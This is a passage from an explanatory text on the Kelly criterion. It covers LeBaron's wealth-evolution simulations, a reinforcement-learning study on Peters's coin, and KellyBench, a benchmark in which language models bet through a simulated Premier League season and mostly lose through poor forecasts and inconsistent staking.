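This is a real case of emergence, since nobody wrote the rule into the programs or scored them by how closely they followed it. But the experimenters chose to carry wealth over from round to round and to rank programs by it in tournaments. If they had ranked programs only by their gains in the latest round, a program that put everything into the asset most likely to pay off would have come first, or tied for first, 70% of the time. The process was also slow by human standards, since 250,000 rounds at one per trading day would take about a thousand years.

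### LeBaron's momentum traders

Wealth can also shift between strategies even when nobody copies anyone. LeBaron (2007), in *Wealth Evolution and Distorted Financial Forecasts*, calls this passive learning, as opposed to active learning, in which people change strategy to do better. He simulated investors who divide their wealth each week between a safe asset and a risky one, and assumed that their trades do not affect prices.

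In LeBaron's first test, the investors knew the risky asset's average return and volatility, and differed only in relative risk aversion, γ, which was 0.5, 1 or 2. The log investors (γ = 1) eventually owned nearly all the wealth, as the theory predicts. But on average over 100 runs, they took 30 to 40 years to pull clearly ahead, and results still varied widely between runs after 500 years. With his figures, a log investor borrows to hold 175% of wealth in the risky asset, while an investor with γ = 2 holds 87.5%. The log investor needs about 350 years to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the γ = 2 investor.

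LeBaron then made returns slightly predictable, so that investors had to forecast them from past returns. He gave them 143 forecasting rules, which differed in how much weight they put on the latest return and in how quickly their forecasts returned to the long-run average. The best possible rule puts a weight of 0.0164 on the latest return. When all the investors had log utility, wealth became concentrated around this rule.

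When all the investors had γ = 3, LeBaron found that wealth instead gathered around a rule that had a weight of 0.06 and treated every change in the expected return as permanent. Investors who follow such a rule buy after prices have risen and sell after they have fallen, which is known as momentum trading. Wealth had begun to drift towards these investors within five simulated years, and the bias towards them was large after 20.

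The likely reason is that an investor with γ = 3 responds to any forecast only a third as strongly as a log investor does. If that investor also overreacts to recent returns by a factor of about three, the two effects offset each other and the investor trades almost as a Kelly bettor would. In the market for heads and tails claims, a cautious trader with an over-optimistic belief gained from similarly offsetting errors. LeBaron's population contained no log investors with accurate forecasts, so selection favoured the investors who traded most like them.

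The momentum rule makes these investors rich, but by their own standards it is worth only as much as a certain return of 2.9% a year, while accurate forecasts are worth 5.25%. Investors who learn by asking which rule serves them best will therefore move to accurate forecasts and go on staking about a third of the Kelly fraction, while those who copy the richest will become momentum traders. LeBaron expects both kinds of learning to operate in real markets and to push investors towards different rules. His simulations leave out an important check on momentum trading, which is that many people buying the same rising share change its price.

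### A learner on Peters's coin

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to raise the average total reward it collects. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) show in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* what can go wrong when gains compound. They use Peters's coin, which adds 50% to the money at risk or takes away 40%. The program starts with $100, chooses what share of its wealth to risk on each toss, and receives the gain or loss in dollars as its reward.

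These rewards add up to the total change in wealth, so the program is trained to maximise average final wealth. As with the 60% coin, that means betting everything, although the Kelly fraction here is 25%.

Baumann and colleagues report that proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, learned stakes that were less harmful than risking everything when trained on this game, but its wealth still shrank over time. A constant stake shrinks wealth over time only if it exceeds 50% of wealth, which is twice the Kelly fraction.

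The algorithm may have stopped short of risking everything because it learned from a limited number of practice games. When everything is at risk for 100 tosses, more than half of the average comes from games with at least 71 heads, and fewer than one game in 60,000 has that many. A learner that plays a few thousand games will probably never encounter one, so it will underestimate the average for large stakes. If this explains the result, the algorithm bet less than its goal required only because it optimised for that goal imperfectly.

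The result changes if the reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth.

| Share at risk | Reward in dollars, first toss | Average | Reward in log wealth, any toss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +12.50 or −10 | +1.25 | +0.118 or −0.105 | +0.006 |
| 100% | +50 or −40 | +5 | +0.405 or −0.511 | −0.053 |

If the reward for each toss is the log of the factor by which wealth changes, the average reward is the growth rate, so a program that learns well will settle on the Kelly fraction. But whoever chooses this reward has in effect given the program log utility, and so has already prescribed Kelly betting.

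The trouble comes from compounding, not from a risk of ruin alone. Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that can take a quick route, worth about 89 points a trip on average, or a safe one worth 80. Each trip on the quick route carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A learner that looks only one trip ahead will choose the quick route. But over 23 trips or more, the safe route has the higher average total, so a learner that counts all its future rewards will choose it without any change to the reward. On Peters's coin, looking further ahead doesn't help, because risking everything has the highest average over any number of tosses.

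### Language models that bet on football

Language models differ from these simple learners because they have already been trained on a great deal of writing about betting. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five language models bet through a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season, with real results and bookmakers' odds. Each model received decades of match data, wrote its own forecasting programs and got new results after each of 120 matchdays. It had to place at least one bet every matchday, but could stake as little as a penny.

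The models' task was to maximise the long-term growth of their money, so Kelly staking would have shown only that they could carry out that task, not whether the rule emerges unprompted. Grady and colleagues also score each matchday by the change in log wealth, the reward that makes Kelly betting optimal.

Each model played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Stakes actually placed |
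|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | Mostly a flat 4% to 8% of its money |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 15% to 25% of the Kelly fraction, often overridden by a minimum bet |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | A flat 5%, quarter Kelly or full Kelly |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | Flat bets, or 5% to 10% of the Kelly fraction |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | Mostly improvised flat bets |

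Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The runs used models from early 2026, and later models may do better.

Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion in its reasoning, but many did not use it. In nine runs, the model sized its bets without any principled rule, and in seven it wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never ran it when betting. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function, then accidentally staked 98% of its money on a single match through a malformed command. In its profitable run, Gemini sized its bets by the formula, but always as if it had £200, so its stakes did not grow with its winnings.

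Better staking would not have made most of these runs profitable, because all five models' forecasts for the matches they bet on were less accurate than the odds. On the first matchday of one run, Claude Opus 4.6 gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, at odds that paid £7 in profit per pound staked. The Kelly fraction for that forecast is 31.5%. The model staked £17 of its £220, almost exactly a quarter of the Kelly stake, and lost. After removing the bookmaker's margin, the odds implied a chance of about 12%. If that was right, the correct stake was zero. The same model later rebuilt its forecasts to rely on the bookmakers' odds and roughly broke even over the season.

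One GPT-5.4 run came close to not betting, the right answer for a bettor without an edge. It compared its forecasts with the odds, concluded that it could not beat them, and bet a penny at a time on 60% of the matchdays. Another GPT-5.4 run used trial and error, tracking the returns from four betting rules and switching to whichever had earned the most so far. It lost 32.9%, the worst result of the model's five runs. There were only 120 matchdays, so the rule with the best record may have been ahead by luck.
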